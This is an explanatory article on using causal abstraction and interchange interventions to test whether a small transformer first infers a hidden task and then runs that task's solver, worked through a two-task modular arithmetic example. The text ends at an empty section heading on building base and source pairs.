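# Testing whether a small transformer selects a task and then executes it: causal abstraction methods

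## Select-then-execute algorithms and how interventions test for them

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm internally, rather than just producing the same answers. A researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model, proposes which parts of the network correspond to the model's variables, and then changes those parts to see whether the output changes as the model predicts. One algorithm that can be tested this way first identifies which task the input requires, then runs the procedure for that task.

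The question arises with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, represents each token by a vector of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position. The intermediate values are the network's activations. Transformers can learn a rule from examples in their input alone, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Much of the research on how it works uses small transformers and synthetic data, because the experimenter then knows every task in the training data.

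### The task-mixture setting

The usual format goes back to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). A prompt lists input–output pairs, called demonstrations, and ends with a new input, called the query, whose output the network has to predict. In that paper, the pairs in each prompt came from a new random linear function of 20 variables. In a task mixture, each training sequence instead comes from one of several tasks, and no token names the task.

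Papers differ in what they count as a task. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on functions of the form ax + by mod 29, where the pair (a, b) defines the task. The network received triples of x, y and the result, but never a or b. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) used regression problems with 16 inputs, split into four non-overlapping groups of four. Only one group matters in each problem, and the hidden task is which one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) define a task as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The current state serves as the query.

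The select-then-execute claim says that a network of this kind first uses the demonstrations to set an internal quantity, the task variable T, whose value says which task the context calls for. Only the solver for that task, the part of the computation that produces answers for it, then runs on the query. Han and colleagues describe in-context learning in nearly these terms, as inference of a latent concept followed by "selective algorithm application". They derive the description from a Bayesian formula:

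p(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, z) P(z | D) dz

Here D stands for the demonstrations, x for the query, y for its answer and z for the task. The formula averages the predictions of all tasks, weighted by each task's probability, rather than selecting one task. Averaging and selecting give the same result only when the demonstrations rule out all tasks but one, so the claim that a transformer selects a task and then executes it needs separate evidence. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, a 2026 paper on a related problem, still lists how a transformer selects the correct rule as an open question.

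Selection is most plausible when the tasks are few enough for the network to store. He and colleagues found that six-layer models could solve functions absent from training once the training set held about 256 of the 841 possible functions. They infer that with fewer tasks the network classifies the sequence as one of the tasks it has memorized, and that with more it uses a general method. Gibson and colleagues report a similar divide. With few chains, their two-layer network ends up identifying the chain and using transition probabilities stored in its weights, a method that needs a shorter sequence to predict well. With many chains, it counts the transitions in the current sequence. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) controls this shift through the training data. Three major tasks supply about 90% of the sequences and a pool of minor tasks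 supplies the rest, and enlarging the pool pushes the network from memorizing towards generalizing.

### A two-task example

A much smaller mixture, invented for illustration and loosely related to the functions of He and colleagues, shows how the tests work. Task 1 is f1(x) = (x + 2) mod 7 and task 2 is f2(x) = 3x mod 7, where "mod 7" means keeping only the remainder after division by 7.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
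|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1(x) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| f2(x) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A sequence might contain the demonstrations 2 → 4 and 6 → 1, followed by the input 4. Both demonstrations fit task 1 but not task 2, so the correct output is 6. Any single demonstration is enough to identify the task except 1 → 3, which fits both, so the task is ambiguous when a context contains only that demonstration.

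Suppose a small transformer learns this mixture and answers every query correctly whenever the context determines the task. It may be selecting between two solvers, but other computations could give the same answers. Both tasks are straight lines in arithmetic modulo 7, with slope 1 and intercept 2 for task 1, and slope 3 and intercept 0 for task 2. From 2 → 4 and 6 → 1, a network could compute the slope as (1 − 4)/(6 − 2), which is 1 modulo 7, then the intercept as 4 − 2 = 2, and then the answer for the query 4 as 1 × 4 + 2 = 6. This calculation has no step that chooses between the two tasks, and it gives the right answer whenever the two demonstrations are different. The network could also compute both tasks' answers to the query, 6 and 5, and discard one at the end.

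Behaviour can rule out some of these possibilities. A network that calculates slopes should also handle 2x + 1, which was not in its training data, while one that chooses between two stored solvers should not. By the same reasoning, He and colleagues infer a change of method from accuracy on seen and unseen tasks. Gibson and colleagues likewise compare the network's predictions with those of four ideal predictors before examining its internals. Such comparisons work only when the candidate algorithms give different outputs for some input. A network that runs one solver and a network that runs both but keeps one answer give the same output on every sequence, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them.

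### Why decoding the task does not show that the network uses it

A researcher can next look for the task in the activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal values. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a threshold. In the two-task example, a linear probe that recovered the task perfectly at the query's position would be informative, because a linear probe on the raw tokens cannot do so. Such a probe computes a score by adding a contribution from the demonstration's input to one from its output. Leaving out x = 1, both tasks map the same six inputs onto the same six outputs, so the score has the same total over the six demonstrations of task 1 as over the six of task 2. It therefore cannot be above the threshold for all the demonstrations of task 1 and below it for all those of task 2. If a linear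 probe succeeds deeper in the network, some layer has already combined the demonstration's input and output.

A probe does not intervene on the computation, so it does not show whether any later layer uses the information it decodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that a system merely represents from information that its downstream computations use.

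*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a network that encodes a value it doesn't use. The network adds three integers i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. The first unit therefore has no effect on the output, even though a probe recovers i + j from it without error. The probe result alone could lead one to conclude that the network adds i and j first and then adds k.

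Trained networks show the same gap. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but interventions identified only a few. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a language model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise was most decodable at layer 8, where it had no causal effect; the effect began near layer 36. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in networks that solve Sudoku, maze and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ablating the directions found by probes had effects that were weak or comparable to those of random controls.

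*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two reasoning tasks in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. A probe on the full activation vector told the tasks apart with perfect accuracy, and single random directions gave an average accuracy of 0.825. The direction with a very strong effect under intervention gave only 0.540, close to guessing. The prompts for the two tasks differ so much in wording that task identity can be decoded almost anywhere in the network. The two-task example avoids this kind of decoding because its tasks share all their tokens, but a network could still compute which task it was given without using that information.

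*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision transformers that count objects, points out that replacing activations identifies which tokens influence a prediction, but not whether they do so by carrying reliable task information. The output could change merely because the replacement disrupted the model's computation. Researchers using causal abstraction address this by specifying in advance the exact output each intervention should produce.

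### Causal models and the task swap

Those predictions come from a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and lets everything downstream compute as usual.

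The high-level model is the hypothesis. For the two-task example, it needs four variables: the demonstrations D, the query X, the task variable T and the answer Y. T is 1 if D fits f1 and 2 if D fits f2. Y is f1(X) when T is 1 and f2(X) when T is 2. A finer version adds a variable for each solver, which distinguishes this hypothesis from one in which both solvers run and T selects one of their answers. The low-level model is the network itself, with one variable for each activation and mechanisms determined by the weights. The experimenter can read and set every activation exactly.

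An alignment connects the two models. It assigns each high-level variable a set of low-level variables, with no overlap between sets, and a map from the values of that set to the values of the high-level variable. Activations that belong to no set are not part of the explanation. The inputs and outputs of the two models correspond in an obvious way, so the main choice is the site for T, which consists of a layer, one or more token positions, and a component of the network. Suppose the site is the vector at the query's position after the first layer. The inputs then determine the map, because any vector the network produces there on a task 2 sequence maps to T = 2. If a task 1 sequence and a task 2 sequence produced the same vector, the map would have to give that vector two values, and the alignment would fail.

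An interchange intervention tests an alignment using two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations at the site. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, replaces the activations at the site with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. In the high-level model, the corresponding intervention sets the task variable T to its value on the source and keeps the base's query. An interchange intervention that targets T alone is a task swap.

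Many researchers use the term activation patching, which is wider and also covers replacing activations with zeros or noise. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note the argument that using values from real inputs limits the site to values that actually occur there. But combining such a value with the rest of the base run can still create a state that no ordinary input produces.

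In one example, the base input shows task 1 with the demonstrations 2 → 4 and 6 → 1. Its query is 4, and the answer is 6. The source input shows task 2 with the demonstrations 3 → 2 and 0 → 0. Its query is 5, and the answer is 1. The swap sets T to 2 and keeps the query 4, so the high-level model predicts f2(4) = 12 mod 7 = 5, which is not the answer to either input. The two tasks and two queries give four different answers, so the network's output is informative even when the prediction fails.

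| Output after the swap | What it equals | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | f2(4) | The task came from the source and the query stayed: the swap succeeded |
| 6 | f1(4) | The swap had no effect |
| 1 | f2(5) | The query came across together with the task |
| 0 | f1(5) | The query came across and the task did not |
| 2, 3 or 4 | none of these | The inserted vector disrupted the computation |

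At this site, the swap may well produce an output of 1. The network produces its answer at the query's position, so the vector there is likely to hold the query as well as any task information the first layer has gathered. Copying the whole vector moves both. At a late layer, the vector may already contain the source's finished answer, which would also give 1. Moving the task without the query may require replacing only a subspace of the vector, which a method such as distributed alignment search (DAS) can look for by gradient descent. An output of 6 also has more than one possible explanation. The site may hold no task information, or it may hold task information that has no effect on later layers. The later layers may also work out the task again from the demonstrations, which the swap left unchanged.

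Geiger and colleagues set out the method in a 2021 paper, using the same kind of arithmetic as an example. A network adds three numbers, and one site is hypothesized to store the sum of the first two. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the causal model predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, while the base alone gives 6 and the source alone gives 15. The paper describes three stages: formulating a causal model, searching for an alignment, and verifying it with interchange interventions.

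### Exact abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap is weak evidence, since a network that answered at random would give 5 one time in seven. Write N(b, L ← s) for the network's output on base b when the site L takes its value from source s, and H(b, T ← s) for the high-level model's output on b when T takes its value from s. The high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network under the alignment if

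N(b, L ← s) = H(b, T ← s) for every base b and every source s.

In the two-task example, with one informative demonstration per context, there are 2 × 6 × 7 = 84 inputs and 84² = 7,056 ordered pairs. That is few enough to test every pair, and a single failure refutes the abstraction. With several intermediate variables, the condition has to hold for interventions on each of them and on combinations of them.

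A failed swap counts against the high-level model only for the alignment under test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small network that correctly computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2, and it answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose that h1 stores the first input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the high-level model predicts "true" after the swap, but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and answers "false". The hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so every swap succeeds if the rotation is undone and each input is aligned with one of the new axes.

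Larger trained networks seldom meet the exact condition under any alignment that anyone has tried. Geiger and colleagues did not expect it of their BERT model in 2021, which classified about 88% of test examples correctly. They sampled 1,000 examples, ran all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest subset of examples within which every pair passed. A simpler measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), came with the work on training networks to match a causal model in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). It is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For n pairs of a base and a source,

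IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[ N(bᵢ, L ← sᵢ) = H(bᵢ, T ← sᵢ) ]

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. If 6,350 of the 7,056 pairs in the two-task example agree, the IIA is 0.90.

The 2023 theory paper explains how this is an approximate version of abstraction. A graded measure requires three choices: how to score the similarity between the network's state, translated into high-level terms, and the high-level model's state; which interventions to try, and how often; and how to summarize the scores in one number. IIA scores 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, draws interventions from a distribution of pairs that the experimenter picks, and takes the mean. An IIA of 0.90 could therefore reflect scattered failures or failures that all fall on one task, and a different distribution of pairs can give a different number for the same network and alignment. For example,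 if every base serves as its own source, the copying changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

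## Writing the hypothesis and its rivals as causal models

IIA measures how well one causal model predicts a network's behaviour under intervention, without comparing that model with others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that two contradictory explanations can both have a high IIA. This happens even in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms against every subset of the network's neurons and found several perfect alignments for each.

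Anyone claiming that a network selects a task and then executes it also has to write down the alternative hypotheses in enough detail to calculate what each one predicts for a given intervention.

### Five models of the two-task network

All five models take the demonstrations D and the query X as inputs and output the answer Y, but they differ in the variables in between. The task t(D) is 1 if the demonstrations fit f1(x) = (x + 2) mod 7 and 2 if they fit f2(x) = 3x mod 7.

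The select-then-execute model has a task variable T and a variable for each solver's output, R1 and R2:

T = t(D)

R1 = f1(X) if T = 1, otherwise ∅

R2 = f2(X) if T = 2, otherwise ∅

Y = R1 if T = 1, and R2 if T = 2

The null value ∅ means that a variable holds no result. Every variable in a causal model must have a value, so the equations need ∅ for the output of a solver that did not run. In their 2023 theory paper, Geiger and colleagues use a similar symbol in a causal model of a sorting algorithm to mark variables that a short list leaves unused. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use null values to join several causal models into one. They divide the possible inputs into groups, assign one model to each group, and set the other models' variables to ∅. In one example, a network that adds three numbers starts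 with the first two if the first number is 3 or less, and with the last two if the first number is between 4 and 6.

The equations above follow the scheme of Pîslar and colleagues, except that T, not the input itself, determines which variables are active. If R2 depended directly on D, setting T to 2 in a task 1 context would leave R2 at ∅, and the model would produce no answer. Because R2 depends on T, the same intervention makes solver 2 run on the base's query.

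In the compute-all-then-select model, both solvers always run:

T = t(D)

R1 = f1(X)

R2 = f2(X)

Y = R1 if T = 1, and R2 if T = 2

With the demonstrations 2 → 4 and 6 → 1 and the query 4, R1 is 6, R2 is 5, and T picks the 6. The select-then-execute model has the same values for T, R1 and Y on this input, but its R2 is ∅.

The weighted-mixture model keeps both solvers and replaces T with two weights that add up to 1:

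w1 = P(task 1 | D) and w2 = P(task 2 | D)

P(Y = y) = w1 · 1[R1 = y] + w2 · 1[R2 = y]

Its output is a probability for each of the seven possible answers. Bayes' rule gives each task's weight as the probability of the demonstrations under that task times the task's frequency in training, divided by the sum of this product over both tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* describes this as looking up each task's prediction and mixing the results.

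The context-statistics model has no task variable. It is the slope calculation from the two-task example, written for any two different demonstrations x₁ → y₁ and x₂ → y₂, with slope A and intercept B:

A = (y₁ − y₂)/(x₁ − x₂) mod 7

B = y₁ − A·x₁ mod 7

Y = A·X + B mod 7

Dividing by n modulo 7 means multiplying by the number whose product with n leaves a remainder of 1.

The joint-code model has a single intermediate variable:

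C = c(D, X)

Y = g(C)

C has 14 possible values, one for each combination of task and query, and g is a lookup table from those values to answers. No part of C represents the task alone. *Task Vector Geometry* tests for roughly the opposite arrangement, in which a hidden state is the sum of a shared average, a task vector and a vector for the current token. The interaction between task and token is what remains after subtracting that sum. In a six-layer network trained on Markov chains, the interaction's share of the variance that task and token together account for rose from less than 0.1% at the first layer to 51% at the last.

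A late rise of this kind is weak support for the joint-code model. By the last layer, the vector is likely to hold an answer, which depends on task and query together under all five models. The joint-code model also requires that no earlier site hold the task separately. Successful interventions on C are weak support for it too. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, and a causal model whose only intermediate variable was the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer. That causal model doesn't specify the steps of the addition, so its score can't reveal whether the network follows any particular steps. The joint-code model is similarly unspecific, and it becomes persuasive only if serious attempts to move the task without the query keep failing.

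Other causal models are possible besides these five. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps.

### Agreement on ordinary inputs

The inputs cover every context that contains two different demonstrations of the same task. At most one of the two can be the ambiguous 1 → 3, so the task is always clear. With 2 tasks, 7 × 6 ordered pairs of demonstrations and 7 queries, there are 588 inputs.

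The five models give the same answer on all 588 inputs. The select-then-execute and compute-all-then-select models both give f1(X) in a task 1 context and f2(X) in a task 2 context, by construction. In the weighted-mixture model, the wrong task gives at least one demonstration a probability of zero, so its weight is 0 and the correct task's weight is 1. In the context-statistics model, two points determine exactly one line modulo 7, which is the correct task's line. The joint-code model's lookup table contains the correct answers. A network that gets all 588 inputs right therefore supports the five models equally.

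Shorter contexts help a little in distinguishing the models. After a single demonstration such as 3 → 5, the task is clear, but the context-statistics model as written has no slope to compute. A network that answers correctly in that case must be doing something other than, or in addition to, what that model describes.

With noisy data, the weighted-mixture and selection models agree only when the context is long. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies sequences in which each state depends on the state k steps earlier, and the hidden task is the lag k. The best possible prediction averages the predictions from each lag, weighted by that lag's probability. As the sequence grows, the weight of the most likely lag approaches 1, so averaging gives nearly the same prediction as selecting that lag.

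D'Angelo and colleagues also constructed a three-layer transformer in which a single parameter, β, controls how far the network mixes lags or selects one. The first two layers compute a score for each lag from the transitions seen so far. In the third layer, attention weights the candidate tokens in proportion to exp(β × score) and copies their weighted average, which the output layer turns into a prediction. The network mixes the lags when β is moderate and copies only one token when β is very large, as it also became in their trained networks. The large-β case counts as select-then-execute even though the early layers score every lag, because the causal model restricts which solver runs on the query but allows the network to evaluate every task while setting T.

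### The claims inside select-then-execute

The select-then-execute model makes several claims at once, and a network could satisfy some of them without the others.

The most basic claim is that a task variable exists. The task swap tests this claim. If the variable exists, the swap in the earlier example should change the output from 6 to 5.

T should also be independent of the query. To test this, the experimenter repeats the swap with every source query from 0 to 6, and the output should be 5 each time. If the site also carries the query, the output will follow the source through 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. Copying T from another task 1 input with a different query should leave the base's answer at 6. The causal graph in *Look Before You Leap* (2023), a study of how language models retrieve information from a prompt, similarly handles the request and the context separately and then combines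 them.

Another claim is that T takes one value at a time. An ambiguous context, containing only 1 → 3, is a useful source for testing this. If T has to take one value, copying the task information from this source into a base with the query 4 should produce a confident 6 or a confident 5. If the network holds weights over the tasks instead, the prediction should be split between 6 and 5. One could also insert a vector partway between the two tasks' typical vectors. *Task Vector Geometry* reports such an experiment, in which the outputs moved towards the matching mixture of predictions. But perhaps no real input produces such a vector. In Geiger and colleagues' construction for interchange interventions, activations that no input produces have no high-level meaning, so the causal model makes no prediction about them. An ambiguous source avoids this problem because its activations come from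 an actual input.

The model also implies that the solvers are distinct, which an experimenter can test by damaging parts of the network and comparing the harm to each task. Finally, it implies that only the selected solver runs. Testing this requires intervening on the output of the solver that T did not select.

Compute-all-then-select satisfies all of these claims except the last, so the two models are easy to confuse and the most common intervention cannot distinguish them.

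### What a task swap cannot separate

Both models output 5 in the task swap when the base has task 1 and query 4 and the source has task 2. In the select-then-execute model, setting T to 2 makes solver 2 run on the query, so R2 becomes f2(4) = 5 and Y is 5. In the compute-all-then-select model, R2 is already 5 before the swap, and setting T to 2 changes which finished answer becomes Y.

The same holds for every base b and source s. In both models, the output after the swap is the source's task applied to the base's query:

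H(b, T ← s) = f1(X_b) if t(D_s) = 1, and f2(X_b) if t(D_s) = 2

Geiger and colleagues use the term marginalization for removing variables from a causal model and connecting the causes of each removed variable directly to its effects. Removing R1 and R2 from either model leaves the same model, in which T = t(D) and Y is the chosen task's function of X. The two models differ only in variables that a task swap does not intervene on. Their IIA for T is therefore identical at any site and for any set of pairs, so running more swaps or searching further for the right subspace will not distinguish them.

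Two of the other rivals can pass the same test. Copying the weights from an unambiguous task 2 source sets them to 0 and 1, so the weighted-mixture model also outputs 5. Copying the slope and intercept together sets A to 3 and B to 0, so the context-statistics model outputs 3 × 4 + 0, which is 5 modulo 7. When all inputs come from the two training tasks, the pair (A, B) takes only two values, so it behaves exactly like a task variable. A successful swap here counts against the joint-code model but doesn't rule out the other four.

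The context-statistics model is the easiest of these to separate because its variables can take values that neither task produces. Suppose the source shows 0 → 1 and 2 → 5, which fit 2x + 1. Copying A and B from this source into a base with the query 4 should give 2 × 4 + 1, which is 2 modulo 7. If the network instead chooses between two stored tasks, T has only two possible values, and neither represents 2x + 1.

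### Copying the output of the unused solver

To distinguish select-then-execute from compute-all-then-select, the experimenter has to replace R2's value with the value it takes on an input that did not need solver 2.

That requires a candidate site for R2, which the experimenter can find using task 2 inputs. If the base and source are both task 2 inputs, with queries 4 and 5 respectively, copying R2 from the source into the base should change the answer from 5 to 1 under both models. Once a site passes this check, the experimenter keeps the site and changes the source.

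The new source is a task 1 input with the demonstrations 2 → 4 and 6 → 1 and the query 5, so its own answer is f1(5) = 0. The base is a task 2 input with the demonstrations 3 → 2 and 0 → 0 and the query 4, so its own answer is f2(4) = 5. The experimenter copies only R2.

Under compute-all-then-select, solver 2 ran on the source even though its result went unused, so R2 holds f2(5) = 1. In the base, T is 2 and Y takes the value of R2, so the output after copying is 1. Under select-then-execute, R2 is ∅ on the source, so there is no value to copy. The experimenter can still copy the activations at the site, but they represent "no result". This causal model does not predict which digit the network will then produce, only that the digit will not depend on f2 of the source's query. One match could be chance, so the experimenter should repeat the test with all seven source queries, for which compute-all-then-select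 predicts the outputs 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4, in order.

An ordinary transformer applies the same weight matrices to every input, so nothing in it literally switches off. Saying that solver 2 "did not run" on task 1 inputs therefore has to mean that the activations at the site do not carry f2(X) in a form that later layers can use. In an intermediate case, those activations might carry a weak version of solver 2's answer, and copying it would raise the probability of 1 without making it the top answer.

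The output would also be 1 if the site held the query rather than solver 2's output, because the copy would give solver 2 a query of 5 instead of 4. The control for this confound is to make the same copy into a task 1 base whose query is also 4. If the site holds the query, the answer changes from 6 to f1(5) = 0. If it holds only solver 2's output, the answer stays at 6, because Y does not depend on R2 when T is 1.

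The two bases together distinguish several other things the copy might have moved:

| What the copy moved from the task 1 source with query 5 | Task 2 base, query 4 | Task 1 base, query 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only solver 2's output | 1 | 6 |
| The query | 1 | 0 |
| The task | 6 | 6 |
| The source's finished answer | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 5 | 6 |

The network might keep a separate copy of the query that feeds only solver 2. Moving that copy would also give 1 and then 6, even if solver 2 had not run on the source. The site therefore has to come after the components that compute f2.

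A positive result on this test is stronger evidence than a negative one. If the outputs follow f2 of the source's query and the control holds, the network computed an answer it did not use, which is direct evidence against select-then-execute. If the outputs do not follow f2, solver 2 may not have run, or its answer may be stored at another site or in another format. A negative result becomes stronger evidence only as the experimenter tries more sites.

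### One answer or a split between two

The weighted-mixture model also runs both solvers, so it makes the same prediction about R2 as compute-all-then-select. It behaves differently when the context does not determine the task.

Suppose the only demonstration is 1 → 3 and the query is 4. Task 1 gives 6 and task 2 gives 5. The select-then-execute and compute-all-then-select models need a rule for ties, such as "choose task 1", and under any such rule they assign probability 1 to a single answer. If the tasks were equally common in training, the weighted-mixture model assigns probability 0.5 to 6 and 0.5 to 5. Seven lines pass through the point (1, 3), one for each slope, and each has a different value at x = 4. If the network treats these lines as equally likely, the context-statistics model assigns probability 1/7 to every answer from 0 to 6.

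IIA as defined so far compares only the network's top answer with the predicted answer, which hides the difference between selecting and mixing. A network that gives 6 a probability of 0.51 and 5 a probability of 0.49 counts as agreeing with "choose task 1", just like one that gives them 0.98 and 0.02. Yet the 0.51 and 0.49 split is almost exactly what the weighted-mixture model predicts.

Measuring the distance between whole distributions brings the difference back. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the distribution that a causal model predicts and Q is the network's output, then

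KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

with the sum running over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

| Network's output | Distance from "choose task 1" | Distance from the even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with 0.51, 5 with 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.0002 |
| 6 with 0.98, 5 with 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.27 |

Gibson and colleagues use this divergence to decide which of their four ideal predictors a network resembles. They average it over an equal mix of sequences from the training chains and from newly drawn chains. They apply it to ordinary inputs, but it works equally well after an intervention. The theory of Geiger and colleagues allows it to replace the all-or-nothing match in IIA.

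The usual training loss gives some reason to expect a split. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer. If 6 and 5 are each correct half the time, giving each a probability of 0.5 produces an average loss of 0.69, while giving them 0.98 and 0.02 produces 1.97. Training that often includes ambiguous contexts therefore favors splitting the probability between the possible answers.

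A split would not rule out task selection, however, because T could have a third value, "undecided", with its own solver that outputs both answers. The weights in this example are always 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or one half each, so a three-valued T can reproduce them exactly. Distinguishing the two models requires contexts that make one task somewhat more likely than the other, which noisy demonstrations would provide.

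### Separate solvers or one shared decoder

The equations for select-then-execute give each task its own solver. A network might instead have one decoder that takes both the task and the query as inputs. Gibson and colleagues describe their memorizing network this way. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector, averages these vectors into a task vector φ, and predicts the next state from the current state s with a single function ψ(s, φ). Replacing φ with the task vector from another chain made the network predict according to that chain. This result is consistent with both separate solvers and a single decoder.

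The two-task example shows why. Let u be 0 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. A single formula then covers both tasks:

g(u, X) = (1 + 2u)·X + 2(1 − u) mod 7

This equals X + 2 when u is 0 and 3X when u is 1. The shared decoder and the pair of solvers give the same answer for every task and query, so no intervention on the task, the query or the final answer can distinguish them.

The test on the unused solver's output does not settle this either. A shared decoder contains no R2, so the experimenter would find no value to copy, but the result would look the same if there were two separate solvers and one was inactive.

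"Separate solvers" is a claim about which components carry out each task. Testing it requires damaging selected components, for example by replacing each one's output with its average over many inputs. If the solvers are separate, damaging one set of components should ruin task 1 and spare task 2, and damaging another set should do the reverse, a pattern called a double dissociation. Harm to one task alone is weaker evidence, since that task may just be more fragile. *Task Vector Geometry* reports a double dissociation from removing subspaces of the activations, but it is between two modes of inference, one for the main training tasks and one for new tasks, rather than between the solvers for two known tasks.

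Even a double dissociation does not fully settle whether the network has separate solvers or a shared decoder. In the formula for g, the term 2uX matters only for task 2, and the term 2(1 − u) only for task 1. Damaging the components that compute each term separately would therefore produce a double dissociation, even in a network that one could reasonably describe as having a single decoder. Both tasks use the remaining X, so damaging the components that compute it would harm both. Because the difference between separate solvers and a shared decoder is partly one of degree, the informative measurement is how much of the network both tasks need.

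### Predictions side by side

Mueller and colleagues use the term "counterfactual label" for the output a causal model predicts after an interchange intervention. The table's first three columns give these labels for the interventions above, and the last two give each model's predictions for unusual contexts without intervention. The base query is 4 throughout, and every source query is 5. The joint-code model has no separate task variable, so the task swap copies the whole code.

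| Model | Task swap: task 2 source, task 1 base | Solver 2's output: task 1 source, task 2 base | Solver 2's output: task 1 source, task 1 base | Context 1 → 3 | Context 0 → 1, 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select-then-execute | 5 | No value to copy | 6 | 6 or 5, with confidence | No task fits |
| Compute-all-then-select | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 or 5, with confidence | No task fits |
| Weighted-mixture | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 and 5, each with probability 0.5 | No task fits |
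| Context-statistics | 5, if slope and intercept move together | No such variable | No such variable | 0 to 6, each with probability 1/7 | 2 |
| Joint-code | 1 | No such variable | No such variable | Depends on the lookup table | Depends on the lookup table |

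## Choosing tasks and input pairs that separate the hypotheses

The swap with base query 4 and source query 5 was informative because its four possible answers (6, 5, 1 and 0) all differ. With base query 1 it would have been useless because both tasks answer 3, so the output would match the prediction whether or not the swap changed anything. Coincidences like this raise IIA without supporting any hypothesis. An experimenter can remove most of them by carefully choosing the tasks before training and the input pairs before intervening.

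### Designing the task mixture

All tasks should share one set of possible answers. If task 1 repeated the query as a digit and task 2 repeated it as a letter (A for 0, B for 1 and so on), a swap that changed only the format of the answer would match the causal model on every pair, even though the two tasks need the same computation. A single letter in the context would also identify task 2, so the network would never need to combine a demonstration's input with its output to work out which task it was given.

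Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, deliberately use separate alphabets. Their networks learn three small systems, each with one cause, two effects and its own six tokens. This suits their question of whether a network can transfer a pattern of reasoning from one system to another, but it would make task inference trivial here. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on products from a mixture of finite groups, which are sets with a multiplication-like operation. All the groups share the same 16 tokens, and each sequence assigns them to group elements at random, so a token has no meaning outside its sequence.

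Each query should be equally likely under every task. If task 1 appeared only with queries 0 to 3 and task 2 only with queries 4 to 6, the network could use the query instead of the demonstrations to select a solver. Swapping tasks would also produce combinations that never occurred in training, such as task 2 with query 2, and a failure on those would be hard to interpret.

Tasks should rarely agree on an answer, because swapping them should not change the output where they do. Straight lines modulo 7 work well, since two lines with different slopes agree at exactly one query and two different lines with the same slope never agree. The set should include different slopes, because if every line had the same slope, as x + 2 and x + 5 do, a network could compute one shared answer and add an offset at the end. Swapping the offset would then look like swapping the task. There would also be no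 ambiguous demonstration like 1 → 3 for separating selection from mixing.

Two tasks are enough to run the test, but three or more make it stricter. With two, a swap between different tasks can only lead to the one other task, so the predicted answer depends on the base alone. Any disturbance that switches the network from task 1 to task 2 counts as a success, whatever the source contributed. A third task such as f3(x) = 5x + 1 mod 7 removes this problem. Its answers to queries 0 to 6 are 1, 6, 4, 2, 0, 5 and 3, and it agrees with f1 only at 2 and with f2 only at 3. For a task 1 base with query 4, a task 2 source should produce 5 and a task 3 source should produce 0. There is also an upper limit on the number of tasks, since He and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks use a general method instead.

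### Building the base and source pairs

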